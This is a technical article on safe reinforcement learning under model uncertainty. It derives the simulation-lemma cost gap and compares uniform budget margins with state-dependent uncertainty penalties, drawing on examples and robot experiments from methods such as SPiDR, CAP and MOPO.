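# State-dependent versus uniform pessimism in safe reinforcement learning under model uncertainty

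## Cost budgets and the errors of a learned model

Safe reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to earn reward while keeping the harm it causes, measured as a cost, below a limit. The agent is a program that controls something, often a robot, and learns from the results of its actions. Trial and error on real hardware is slow and sometimes destructive, so many agents plan with a model, either a simulator that engineers wrote or a predictor of the next state that the agent fitted to data. No model is exact, and an agent whose model underestimates harm will settle on unsafe plans. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means planning as if costs were higher than the model predicts. Uniform pessimism uses the same safety margin for all states and actions, while state-dependent pessimism adds more cost where the model is less reliable. Comparing them requires knowing how an error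 in the model affects the real cost.

### The constrained problem

Take a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. At each step it is in some state $s$ (its position, its speed, what stands nearby) and takes an action $a$, after which it lands in a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. It earns a reward $r(s,a)$ for deliveries and incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ for bumping into people. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays at or below a cost budget $d$:

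$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,p^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,p^*) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $p^*$ stands for the real transition probabilities, and $J_r$ is the same kind of sum with rewards in place of costs. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Discounting can also be read as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends at each step, as in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). A cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

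Instead of setting a budget, one could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains why this guarantees little. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, or if 100 was the wrong number. A budget is weak in a different way. It limits an expected total, so the robot can meet it on average and still take an isolated dangerous action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to address this problem.

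The derivation below needs one more quantity, the occupancy of a policy: the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair,

$$\rho_p^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

These shares sum to 1, so recovering a total requires dividing by $1-\gamma$: $J_c(\pi,p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_p^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) use this form in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* to write the planning problem as a linear programme over occupancies. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of the shares, and a balance condition makes the flow into each state match the flow out of it. The transition probabilities appear only in the balance condition. So if the costs are known, a planner with a wrong model $\hat p$ assigns the correct cost to every collision but mispredicts how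 the robot moves through the building.

Model uncertainty is the lack of knowledge of $p^*$, and it differs from randomness in the building itself. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates them by writing the next state as an unknown function of state and action plus a noise term. People will step out of doors at random however much data the robot collects, and the budget already accounts for this because it limits the expected cost. The robot can learn how far it slides on wet tiles, but until it does, its forecast of the expected cost may be wrong, and the budget applies to the real expected cost.

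### From a wrong next state to a broken budget

Fix a policy $\pi$ and let $V_c(s)$ be its real future cost: the discounted cost that the robot would go on to incur from state $s$ in the real building. This equals the cost of the present step plus the discounted future cost of wherever the robot lands,

$$V_c(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^*(\cdot\mid s,a)}V_c(s')\big].$$

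Now run the policy in the model, and at each simulated step write down $\gamma^t\big(V_c(s_t) - \gamma V_c(s_{t+1})\big)$. Summed along the path, these terms cancel in a chain and leave only $V_c(s_0)$, whose average over starting states is the real cost $J_c(\pi,p^*)$. Next replace each $V_c(s_t)$ with the right-hand side of the equation above. The terms $c(s_t,a_t)$ add up to the model's own forecast, $J_c(\pi,\hat p)$. What remains at each step is $\gamma$ times

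$$e(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^*(\cdot\mid s,a)}V_c(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}V_c(s'),$$

the amount by which the model underestimates future cost when it predicts the next state. Adding these remainders with their discounts, and writing the sum as an average over the occupancy, gives the cost gap:

$$J_c(\pi,p^*) - J_c(\pi,\hat p) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_{\hat p}^{\pi}}\big[e(s,a)\big].$$

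This identity is exact, and researchers call both it and the bounds that follow from it the simulation lemma. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes the lemma as a comparison of one policy's value in two decision processes. Lobel and Parr trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration.

A model error affects the cost forecast only if the policy visits the states where the error occurs. If the robot never enters a corridor, its occupancy there is zero, and even a very inaccurate model of that corridor does not affect the forecast. The predicted and actual locations must also differ in future cost. Mispredicting which of two equally quiet spots the robot stops in changes nothing, but failing to predict a short slide on wet tiles beside a busy entrance matters because the slide ends among people. Overestimates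 and underestimates can also offset each other in the average, but a planner cannot count on this because the signs of the errors are unknown.

The planner can compute the occupancy in the formula, which comes from the model, but not the real future cost $V_c$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the counterpart by following real trajectories, which averages the model's future cost over the real occupancy. The planner can compute the future cost in this version, but not the occupancy. Since both formulas contain a quantity the planner cannot compute, a guarantee has to use a bound.

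Even a decent model can lead to violations, because a planner that maximises reward tends to use its whole cost budget. If a policy sits exactly at the limit in the model, the smallest underestimate of cost means that it exceeds the limit in reality. Ma and colleagues tested an agent in 100 random grid worlds of 8 by 8 squares, where it replanned 30 times with a learned model. With no allowance for model error, an average of about 10 of the 30 plans broke the cost limit, although the number varied a great deal between worlds. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies by domain randomization, which uses many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. The policies met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on a real remote-controlled race car and four-legged robot.

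### How much to add at each step

Suppose the planner has a bound $b(s,a)$ that is at least as large as $e(s,a)$ everywhere. The identity then gives

$$J_c(\pi,p^*) \;\le\; J_c(\pi,\hat p) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\hat p}^{\pi}}[b(s,a)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\, b(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

So a cost penalty of $u(s,a) = \gamma\, b(s,a)$ per step is enough. If a policy stays within $d$ in the model after the planner adds this penalty to every predicted cost, it also stays within $d$ in reality. The penalty omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the discounted sum over the episode already supplies it. Since $V_c$ depends on the policy, the bound has to hold for every policy the planner might choose.

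There are two common ways to get $b$. The first multiplies the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, by the largest possible difference in future cost. That difference is $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if no single step costs more than $c_{\max}$. The second assumes that nearby states have similar future costs. If $V_c$ changes by at most $L_C$ per unit of distance, then one can set $b = L_C D_W$, where $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn the model's prediction into the real distribution.

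The first method's guarantee contains two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, one from the number of steps at which the model can err and another from how long the cost can go on after a single error. At $\gamma = 0.99$ their product is 10,000. If the model misplaces one thousandth of the probability on average, the guarantee must allow for about 10 units of cost, when the most a policy can incur is 100 (with $c_{\max}=1$). *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of this bound, also averaged over the model's occupancy, with a constant twice as large.

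It is easy to count one of these two factors twice, and the published penalties are not all the same. Ma and colleagues add $\gamma\beta$ times a bound on the discrepancy between model and reality, where $\beta$ measures the size of the future cost. This is $\gamma b$, as in the derivation. (A line in the middle of their proof omits a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the lemma it leads to is correct.) The penalty in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) correctly contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because there the factor multiplies a constant on the scale of a single step's cost to give a bound on future cost.

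The penalty printed in *SPiDR* appears to contain an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper first proves a correct bound on the gap, the average of $\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}D_W$ over the occupancy, and then moves this whole expression into the cost of each step. But $L_C$ already refers to future cost, and summing over the episode introduces $1/(1-\gamma)$ again. By the derivation above, $\gamma L_C D_W$ suffices. The safety theorem still holds, since a larger penalty only makes the agent more careful, but the penalty is ten times larger than necessary at $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred times at $\gamma = 0.99$. The algorithm used in the experiments replaces the formula with an adjustable multiple of the disagreement between simulators, so the extra factor probably had little effect on the results, but anyone who computed the penalty from the formula would get an agent that is more careful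 than necessary.

### A two-action example

*SPiDR* also contains a three-state example that can be checked by hand. In terms of the delivery robot, $s_0$ is the charging dock where it starts, $s_1$ is a crowded lobby where it makes one delivery and bumps into one person at every step (reward 1, cost 1), and $s_2$ is an empty corridor where nothing happens. Once in the lobby or the corridor, the robot stays there. At the dock it chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, which differ only in the chance of ending up in the lobby. In the simulator this chance is $\frac12+\varepsilon$ for $a_1$ and $\frac12$ for $a_2$; in reality it is $\varepsilon$ higher for both.

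In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The lobby's total discounted cost is 10 measured from arrival, or 9 measured from the dock one step earlier. The budget that As and colleagues set is $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$.

| Action | Chance of lobby, simulated | Chance of lobby, real | Simulated cost | Real cost | Simulated cost plus 0.9 at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
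| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Reward equals cost here, so the planner wants to reach the lobby as often as the budget permits. In the simulator $a_1$ costs 5.4, which is exactly the budget, so the planner takes it. In reality it costs 6.3, and only a policy that always takes $a_2$ is safe. Domain randomization does not help, because all the simulators in the example share the same transition probabilities. A better simulator does not help either, because the construction works for any $\varepsilon$ up to $\frac14$, however small. It does require the budget to equal the simulated cost of $a_1$. With some slack in the budget, a small enough error would not push the real cost over it.

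The model errs only at the dock, where it underestimates the chance of moving to the lobby by 0.1 and hence the future cost by $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$. The robot is at the dock only for the first step, so the dock's occupancy is $1-\gamma = 0.1$. The identity therefore gives a gap of $9 \times 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.9$, which is the whole difference between 6.3 and 5.4. A penalty of $\gamma \times 1.0 = 0.9$ at the dock raises the cost of $a_1$ to 6.3, over the budget, and that of $a_2$ to 5.4, just within it, so the planner now chooses the safe action. The penalty as printed in *SPiDR* is 9 at the dock, which raises the cost of $a_2$ to 13.5 and leaves no policy within the budget.

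Adding 0.9 to the cost of every step, in the lobby and the corridor as well as at the dock, has the same effect, because it also raises the cost of every policy by 9. A planner could do this if the only information available were that the model misplaces at most a tenth of the probability in any state, and not where it does so. The classic form of the simulation lemma, which uses only the largest one-step error, allows a gap of 9 between simulated and true cost here. Lobel and Parr show that this form is loose, because it counts newly misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They replace it with the smallest bound that is valid when only the largest error is known. In this example their bound is about 4.7, which is five times the true gap. With that added, even $a_2$, which costs 4.5 in the simulator, would exceed a budget of 5.4.

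Subtracting exactly 0.9 from the budget, however, would work as well as the penalty at the dock. The limit becomes 4.5, and the planner takes $a_2$. Every policy passes through the dock once, so all policies have the same gap and one number can cover it. In a real building, some routes cross the wet tiles and others avoid them, so the gap differs between routes. The designer then has to decide whether to put the allowance for error in the budget, which tightens the limit equally for every policy, or in the cost of particular states and actions, which penalizes each policy according to where it goes.

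## Uniform pessimism: lowering the budget everywhere

A designer who knows that the model errs, but not where, can add the same amount $u$ to the cost of every step. The discounted sum of this constant is $u/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the policy does, so the planner's condition becomes

$$J_c(\pi,\hat p) + \frac{u}{1-\gamma} \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_c(\pi,\hat p) \le d - \frac{u}{1-\gamma}.$$

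Adding a constant penalty is therefore the same as lowering the budget by a margin $m = u/(1-\gamma)$. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) trains a simulated robot to run as fast as it can, with a cost of 1 for each step on which it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 5, the robot may spend at most 5% of its discounted time above that speed. Adding 0.02 to the cost of every step would raise every policy's total discounted cost by 2. Keeping the original costs and lowering the budget to 3, or 3% of the time, would have the same effect.

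The equivalence holds only if all policies run for the same number of steps. Suppose episodes end when the robot reaches a goal or falls over. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $u = 0.02$, a policy that lasts 100 steps collects about 1.27 in penalties, and one that lasts 10 steps collects 0.19. The constant penalty therefore favours short episodes, including those that end in a fall, whereas lowering the budget does not.

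### The same ranking under a lower limit

Since the margin is the same for every policy, it leaves the differences between their predicted costs unchanged. Suppose the delivery robot can cross the wet tiles beside the entrance or detour through a corridor with a few people in it, and the model predicts the corridor well. If the model misses the slide on the tiles, the tiles may have a lower predicted cost than the detour. As the designer lowers the budget, the planner then has to give up the detour first, which pushes the robot towards the tiles, where the model is wrong. The robot is still safe if the margin is at least as large as the gap between the true and predicted cost of the tiles, but then the detour must meet the same reduced budget even though the model predicted its cost accurately.

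Many solvers enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, a price per unit of cost that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. They look for the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi,\hat p) - \nu\,\big(J_c(\pi,\hat p) - d + m\big).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\nu$, the term $\nu m$ is the same for all policies, so it does not affect which one is best. The margin $m$ can change the policy only by leading the solver to a larger $\nu$, which penalizes all of the robot's predicted cost more heavily, whether or not the prediction is reliable.

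The reward lost by lowering the budget from $d$ to $d-m$ depends on how far below $d$ a safe policy can keep its cost. Suppose a strictly safe baseline policy has a predicted cost of $d-\xi$. At the start of each episode, the robot could choose the baseline with probability $m/\xi$ and otherwise the best policy for the full budget. This mixture has an expected cost of at most $d-m$, so the best policy for the lower budget must earn at least as much reward as the mixture. The margin $m$ therefore reduces predicted reward by at most a fraction $m/\xi$ of the difference between the best full-budget policy and the baseline. With a budget of 5, a baseline cost of 1 and a margin of 2, the loss is at most half of that difference.

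*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) uses a constant margin $\delta$ in the same way and also requires it to be smaller than $\xi$, since the solver is left with a gap of only $\xi-\delta$. The margin offsets the error that remains when the solver stops early. Setting it equal to the desired accuracy $\epsilon$ and running on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations removes the constraint violation and lowers the reward by order $\epsilon$. With more computation, the designer can make this margin as small as they like. More computation doesn't reduce the margin needed for model error, which must be as large as the constraint violation that error can cause.

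### When the margin uses up the budget

If the designer knows only the model's largest error in any state, the constant has to allow for that error at every step. Under the total variation bound, $u$ is then $\gamma\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest share of probability that the model misplaces. The table applies this to the running task and to a second task from Tangri and Calliess, in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards. The second task has a budget of 8, and both tasks have $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$.

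| Largest share of probability misplaced | Penalty per step | Margin | Left of a budget of 5 | Left of a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 4.01 | 7.01 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0495 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 9.90 | −4.90 | −1.90 |

An error of one part in a thousand is enough to make both budgets negative. Lobel and Parr's tighter bound hardly helps, since it lowers the last margin only to about 9.0. The problem is worse for physics simulators, because many are nearly deterministic. If such a simulator misses the next position by a millimetre, the total variation distance counts all of the probability as misplaced. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for near misses, but turning it into a margin requires the constant $L_C$, which designers rarely know.

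Much of this margin can be unnecessary. In the charging-dock example, adding 0.9 to the cost of every step amounts to a budget of $5.4 - 9 = -3.6$, although lowering the budget by 0.9 is enough. A margin is valid if it covers the largest cost gap of any policy, and no policy spends all its time in the worst state unless it can get there immediately and stay. But the designer needs to know where the model errs to calculate that gap, and could use that knowledge to add the cost there instead.

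Since costs are never negative, no policy can meet a negative budget, and only a policy that never incurs any cost can meet a budget of zero. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) point out in *AutoCost* that meeting a limit of zero in expectation is equivalent to being safe in every state. In a building where people step out of doors at random, there may be no policy that meets this limit and still delivers parcels.

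Even where one exists, common solvers have trouble finding it. The primal-dual solver that As and colleagues use changes the multiplier $\nu$ in proportion to $J_c - d$ after each policy update. At $d = 0$, the multiplier can never fall as long as the cost estimate is nonnegative, so every collision during training makes the agent more cautious from then on. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an even sharper response when the solver picks the best multiplier for a fixed policy. That multiplier is zero while the mean cost is within the budget and jumps to its maximum as soon as the cost exceeds it. With a budget of zero, any positive mean cost triggers the jump.

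As and colleagues also use CRPO, a solver that has no Lagrange multiplier. It trains the policy to reduce cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget $d$, and to increase reward otherwise. The estimate comes from a critic, a neural network that predicts future cost. At $d=0$, a slight overestimate is enough to stop the agent from training for reward.

He and colleagues measured the problem in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards. They tested two solvers, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost, and CPO, which imposes the limit on each policy update. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost settled at 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither solver reached zero. They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet but which might make the solvers reduce cost further. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0,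 but lost a lot of reward in both cases. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, describes the likely reason. When an update cannot meet the limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost, and a negative limit can keep it taking such steps. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much the same at negative limits as at zero.

Explanations differ for the failure at a budget of zero. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, blame inaccurate critics, while He and colleagues blame the cost signal, which stays at zero until the robot is already in a hazard and so gives no warning. To address this, they kept the original cost and added a second, state-dependent cost, which they found by an evolutionary search over small neural networks. With the added cost, the trained policies had zero violations in all their environments and earned about as much reward as before, so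 zero violations had been achievable in these tasks and the solvers had failed to achieve it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* had already used a similar "factor of safety", adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Neither added cost measures model error, but both let a designer add caution without changing the budget.

### The race-car tests

As and colleagues compared a lower budget with their own state-dependent penalty on a real remote-controlled car. The car drives to a goal past three obstacles. A collision adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, and each step outside the arena adds a cost of 1. They trained policies in simulation with budgets of 7.5 and 0 and ran them on the car. Lowering the budget reduced the cost on the real car, but the car still exceeded the limit with both budgets. With a budget of 0, the primal-dual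 solver did not converge to a policy that satisfied the constraint. With the state-dependent penalty, the car stayed within the limit and reached the goal.

They offer two explanations. Solvers have difficulty when the budget is near zero, and a uniform margin large enough for the states where the simulator is least reliable is too large for the rest, so it penalizes the agent where the simulator is accurate.

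Excess caution in states where the model is accurate would explain a loss of reward, but not a broken limit. At a budget of 0, the solver's failure is enough to explain the result, so we can't tell how a policy that met the lower budget would have done on the real car. At 7.5, the margin may simply have been too small. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of where the margin is placed from the effect of the solver's failure. As and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly, trying four positive strengths of their penalty on the car, between 45 and 65, but only two budgets, and on a single task. A more informative test would lower the budget in small steps, discard the settings at which the solver fails, and compare the reward of the two methods at equal real cost.

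Severe tightening can work if the budget stays above zero. To get safe starting policies for their running and driving tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained in simulation with cost limits of 0.5 and 1 instead of the real limits of 5 and 8. These cuts equal constant penalties of 0.045 and 0.07 per step. Both policies then had to pass a statistical check of their cost in the target environment, which was also simulated but had stronger motors and different mass and damping. Tangri and Calliess chose each limit from two candidates by testing at the most adverse end of the task's parameter range, so the limits were tuned rather than predicted in advance. The tight limits also sacrificed reward. Later policies, trained without a margin and deployed only after a test on data from the target environment, earned more reward while staying safe.

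Another way to be cautious everywhere is to randomize the simulators more widely. As and colleagues tried this with the car's throttle parameter, which controls how fast it can drive. They trained without a penalty on ranges from (0.4, 0.6), the one they used for the real car, through (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.9). Even with the wider ranges, the policies broke the cost limit when tested in a separate simulator that included tyre forces and a detailed motor. The training simulators used a simplified car that ignores how tyres interact with the ground.

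Widening the throttle range does not add tyre slip, so the training simulators still lacked much of what made the test car hard to control. Domain randomization also limits only the average cost over all simulators. All four ranges are centred on 0.5, so widening them adds slower cars as well as faster ones, and the average cost may barely change. As and colleagues accept that a wider range could improve safety on other problems. Their result applies to a case in which the randomized parameter was not the main source of error. It provides little evidence about a budget margin, which would tighten the limit whatever the source of error.

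### The case for a single margin

A uniform margin requires one number and no estimate of where the model is unreliable. It works with any solver that accepts a budget, and if the agent keeps collecting real data, the designer can reduce the margin as the model improves. Tangri and Calliess prove that a policy which meets the lower budget in simulation stays below the real limit by at least the margin minus a bound on the sim-to-real gap. The margin is therefore the gap the designer has allowed for, in the same units as the budget. This makes it easy to audit, because after the robot has run for a while, an inspector can subtract the simulated cost from the measured cost and check whether the margin was large enough.

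Their bound includes error in the simulator's distribution of starting states, which the cost gap derived above assumed was correct. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the starting probability, the real cost can be up to 1 higher than predicted when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, even if every transition is correct. A lower budget can allow for this error, but a penalty based on the quality of next-state predictions does not respond to it.

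Some transition errors are equally hard to detect. As and colleagues estimate model error from the spread of the next states that several simulators predict, but if all the simulators omit tyre slip, they can agree closely and all be wrong. The theorem behind their estimator therefore bounds the error by a multiple of the spread plus a multiple of $\varepsilon$, along with terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on how far the real dynamics lie from the average of the simulators. Its term is the same for every state and action, so by the equivalence at the start of this section it amounts to a lower budget. The theorem also assumes that the predicted next states always have some minimum spread, without which the estimate could be close to zero however wrong the simulators were. Under this assumption, a large enough multiple of the spread can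 also cover the $\varepsilon$ term, and their algorithm penalizes only the spread.

A uniform margin covers such hidden errors only up to its own size, which the designer has to guess. It can be combined with a state-dependent penalty. For their four-legged robot, As and colleagues count a cost whenever a joint enters the outermost quarter of its range. This safety margin is the same fraction for every joint in every state, and they add the penalty for unreliable predictions on top of it.

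## State-dependent pessimism: adding cost where the model is unreliable

A state-dependent penalty adds to each policy's predicted cost according to where that policy goes. Write $U(\pi)$ for the total discounted penalty that a policy collects in the model. A solver with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ then looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi,\hat p) - \nu\,\big(J_c(\pi,\hat p) + U(\pi) - d\big), \qquad U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

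Lowering the budget instead would replace $U(\pi)$ with the constant $m$. Because $U(\pi)$ differs between policies, it can change which policy is best even at a fixed $\nu$. If the delivery robot's model is poor on the wet tiles and good in the corridor, the penalty falls almost entirely on the tiles, and the robot gives up the route across them first.

Suppose the model's forecast of a policy's cost is wrong by at most $U(\pi)$, in either direction. The policy's cost with the penalty is then at most $J_c(\pi,p^*) + 2U(\pi)$, so the planner may choose any policy whose real cost is at least $2U(\pi)$ below the budget. A well-modelled route needs almost no margin below the budget. But a penalty that is large where the model is wrong and small elsewhere is hard to find without knowing $p^*$.

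### From penalized rewards to penalized costs

The method comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. A planner that uses a model fitted to such data can drift into states that the data do not cover, where the model may be badly wrong. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the reward of every simulated step, where $u$ estimates the model's error. The analysis is the cost derivation with the sign reversed. If $u$ is at least as large as the true error everywhere, the penalized reward is a lower bound on the real reward. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward then has a real reward at least as high as that of any other policy $\pi$ minus twice the penalty that $\pi$ collects.

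In one experiment, the data showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The unpenalized algorithm that MOPO extends scored 14 on average. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best run in the data (2,312). On 12 standard benchmark datasets, MOPO's average score was higher than the unpenalized algorithm's in 11 and lower in one.

Like a reward penalty for collisions, this penalty sets no limit on harm. In 2021, Ma and colleagues published CAP, a method that adds the penalty to the cost instead, so it counts against the budget and no amount of reward can offset it. They note that earlier work, some of it from 2017, had already penalized uncertainty to keep agents out of unsafe regions. However, a cost penalty does not protect the reward. If the best policy stays within $d$ even with the penalty added, $\nu$ is zero and the penalty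 does not affect what the agent does.

SPiDR (As et al., 2025) applies the cost penalty to simulators written by engineers rather than to models learned from data. Reward penalties are also still in use; for example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

### Visit counts and ensembles

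If the number of states is small, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. Let $n(s,a)$ be that count, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Ma and colleagues set

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, $u$ is larger than the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true transition probabilities for all states and actions at once. If $\gamma\beta u$ is added to each step's cost, where $\beta$ is the largest possible future cost, any policy that then meets the budget in the model provably also meets it in reality. Multiplying the number inside the logarithm in $u$ by $K$ extends this guarantee to every policy in a training run of $K$ rounds.

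The formula requires a lot of data. Ma and colleagues' grid worlds have 64 states and 4 actions, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the penalty is $u = 8.9/\sqrt{n}$. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the formula gives no useful bound until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in a given state. Their agent collected 15,000 samples, an average of 59 per state-action pair. The cost limit was 0.1, apparently as an average per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1, bringing the added cost $\gamma\beta u$ below 0.1 would take about 78 million visits to every state-action pair.

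Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can leave the planner with no solution. In practice they use a penalty of the same form, $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with an adjustable $\kappa$. Fixing $\kappa$ at 0.1 reduced the number of unsafe plans from about 10 in 30 to 0.7 and lowered the average return from 0.50 to 0.45. The theorem requires $\kappa$ to be at least 8.9. The experiment therefore supports a penalty that shrinks as the counts grow, but it does not test the guarantee, which applies to much larger penalties.

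Counting fails when states are continuous, because a robot never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds. In that case, MOPO and CAP use an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and $u$ is the largest predicted spread. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. It is also an odd measure of ignorance, because a network's predicted spread mainly describes noise in the data. If all the networks predicted narrow spreads around very different averages, $u$ would be small despite their disagreement. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this the "max aleatory" estimator (aleatory means due to chance) and notes that *MOPO* tried no other, although later work compared several within the same algorithm.

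For tasks with camera images, Ma and colleagues do measure how far the networks' average predictions differ. They multiply the result by a constant to bring it to a usable scale. This constant is 10,000 in their description and 100,000 in their list of settings, so a value of $\kappa$ is hard to interpret without knowing the estimator and scaling used.

### SPiDR's algorithm

SPiDR needs no data from the real robot. It adds a few steps to domain randomization, and training proceeds as follows.

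1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical parameters. For each of them, draw $k$ further simulators from the same distribution as an ensemble.
2. In each simulator of the batch, let the policy choose an action $a_t$ in the current state $s_t$, and record the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. Start every member of the ensemble from the same $s_t$ and $a_t$, run it for one step, and collect the $k$ predicted next states.
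4. Compute the variance of each component of these predictions (each position, angle and speed) and add the variances up. The sum is $v(s_t,a_t)$.
5. Store $c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda v(s_t,a_t)$ as the cost of the step, and continue from the next state found in step 2.
6. Pass the stored trajectories to any solver for constrained problems.

Ordinary domain randomization is the same procedure without steps 3 to 5. The simulators in the ensemble restart from a common state at every step, so their differences do not build up over time, and $v$ measures how far they diverge in a single step.

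Suppose four simulators predict how far the delivery robot slides. On the wet tiles they predict 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm, and on dry floor 9, 9, 11 and 11 cm. In metres, the variances are 0.0125 and 0.0001. With $\lambda = 60$, the penalty is 0.75 on the tiles and 0.006 on the dry floor. The predictions are on average ten times as far from their mean on the tiles, but the penalty is 125 times as large because variance squares the distances. $v$ also depends on the units. Measuring one component of the state in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000.

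The penalty is only needed in training, so the policy does not have to observe the quantities used to compute it. As and colleagues trained a policy that received only small greyscale images of a cartpole, a pole hinged to a moving cart, while the simulator computed $v$ from the true state. The policy met the budget in the test environment, and the penalty lengthened training from about 30 minutes to 33.

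### What the guarantee covers

As and colleagues prove that any policy that solves the penalized problem meets the budget in the real environment. The proof starts from their bound on the cost gap. The theorem's penalty uses the largest distance between real and simulated next states over all the simulators, so it covers that gap for every policy. The theorem does not address how much the penalty reduces reward.

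It requires that the penalized problem has a solution, that the distances are finite, and that future cost changes by at most $L_C$ per unit of distance for every policy. Yu and colleagues considered the same smoothness condition for rewards and called it generally impossible to verify in their setting. Strictly, neither of the real-robot tasks in *SPiDR* meets this smoothness condition. A moving car's cost jumps from 0 to its kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle, and the four-legged robot's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses its limit. Arbitrarily close states can therefore differ in future cost by a fixed amount, so no finite $L_C$ exists.

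The theorem also concerns a penalty that nobody can compute, because it contains the distance to the real dynamics. The theorem behind their estimator, which the previous section described in words, connects this distance to $v$. For any state and action, with high probability,

$$\max_i D_W(\hat p_i,p^*)(s,a) \;\le\; C_1\,v(s,a) + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{k}} + \frac{C_4}{k},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is one of the simulators, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics and each simulator may lie from the simulators' average. Only $v$ depends on the state and action.

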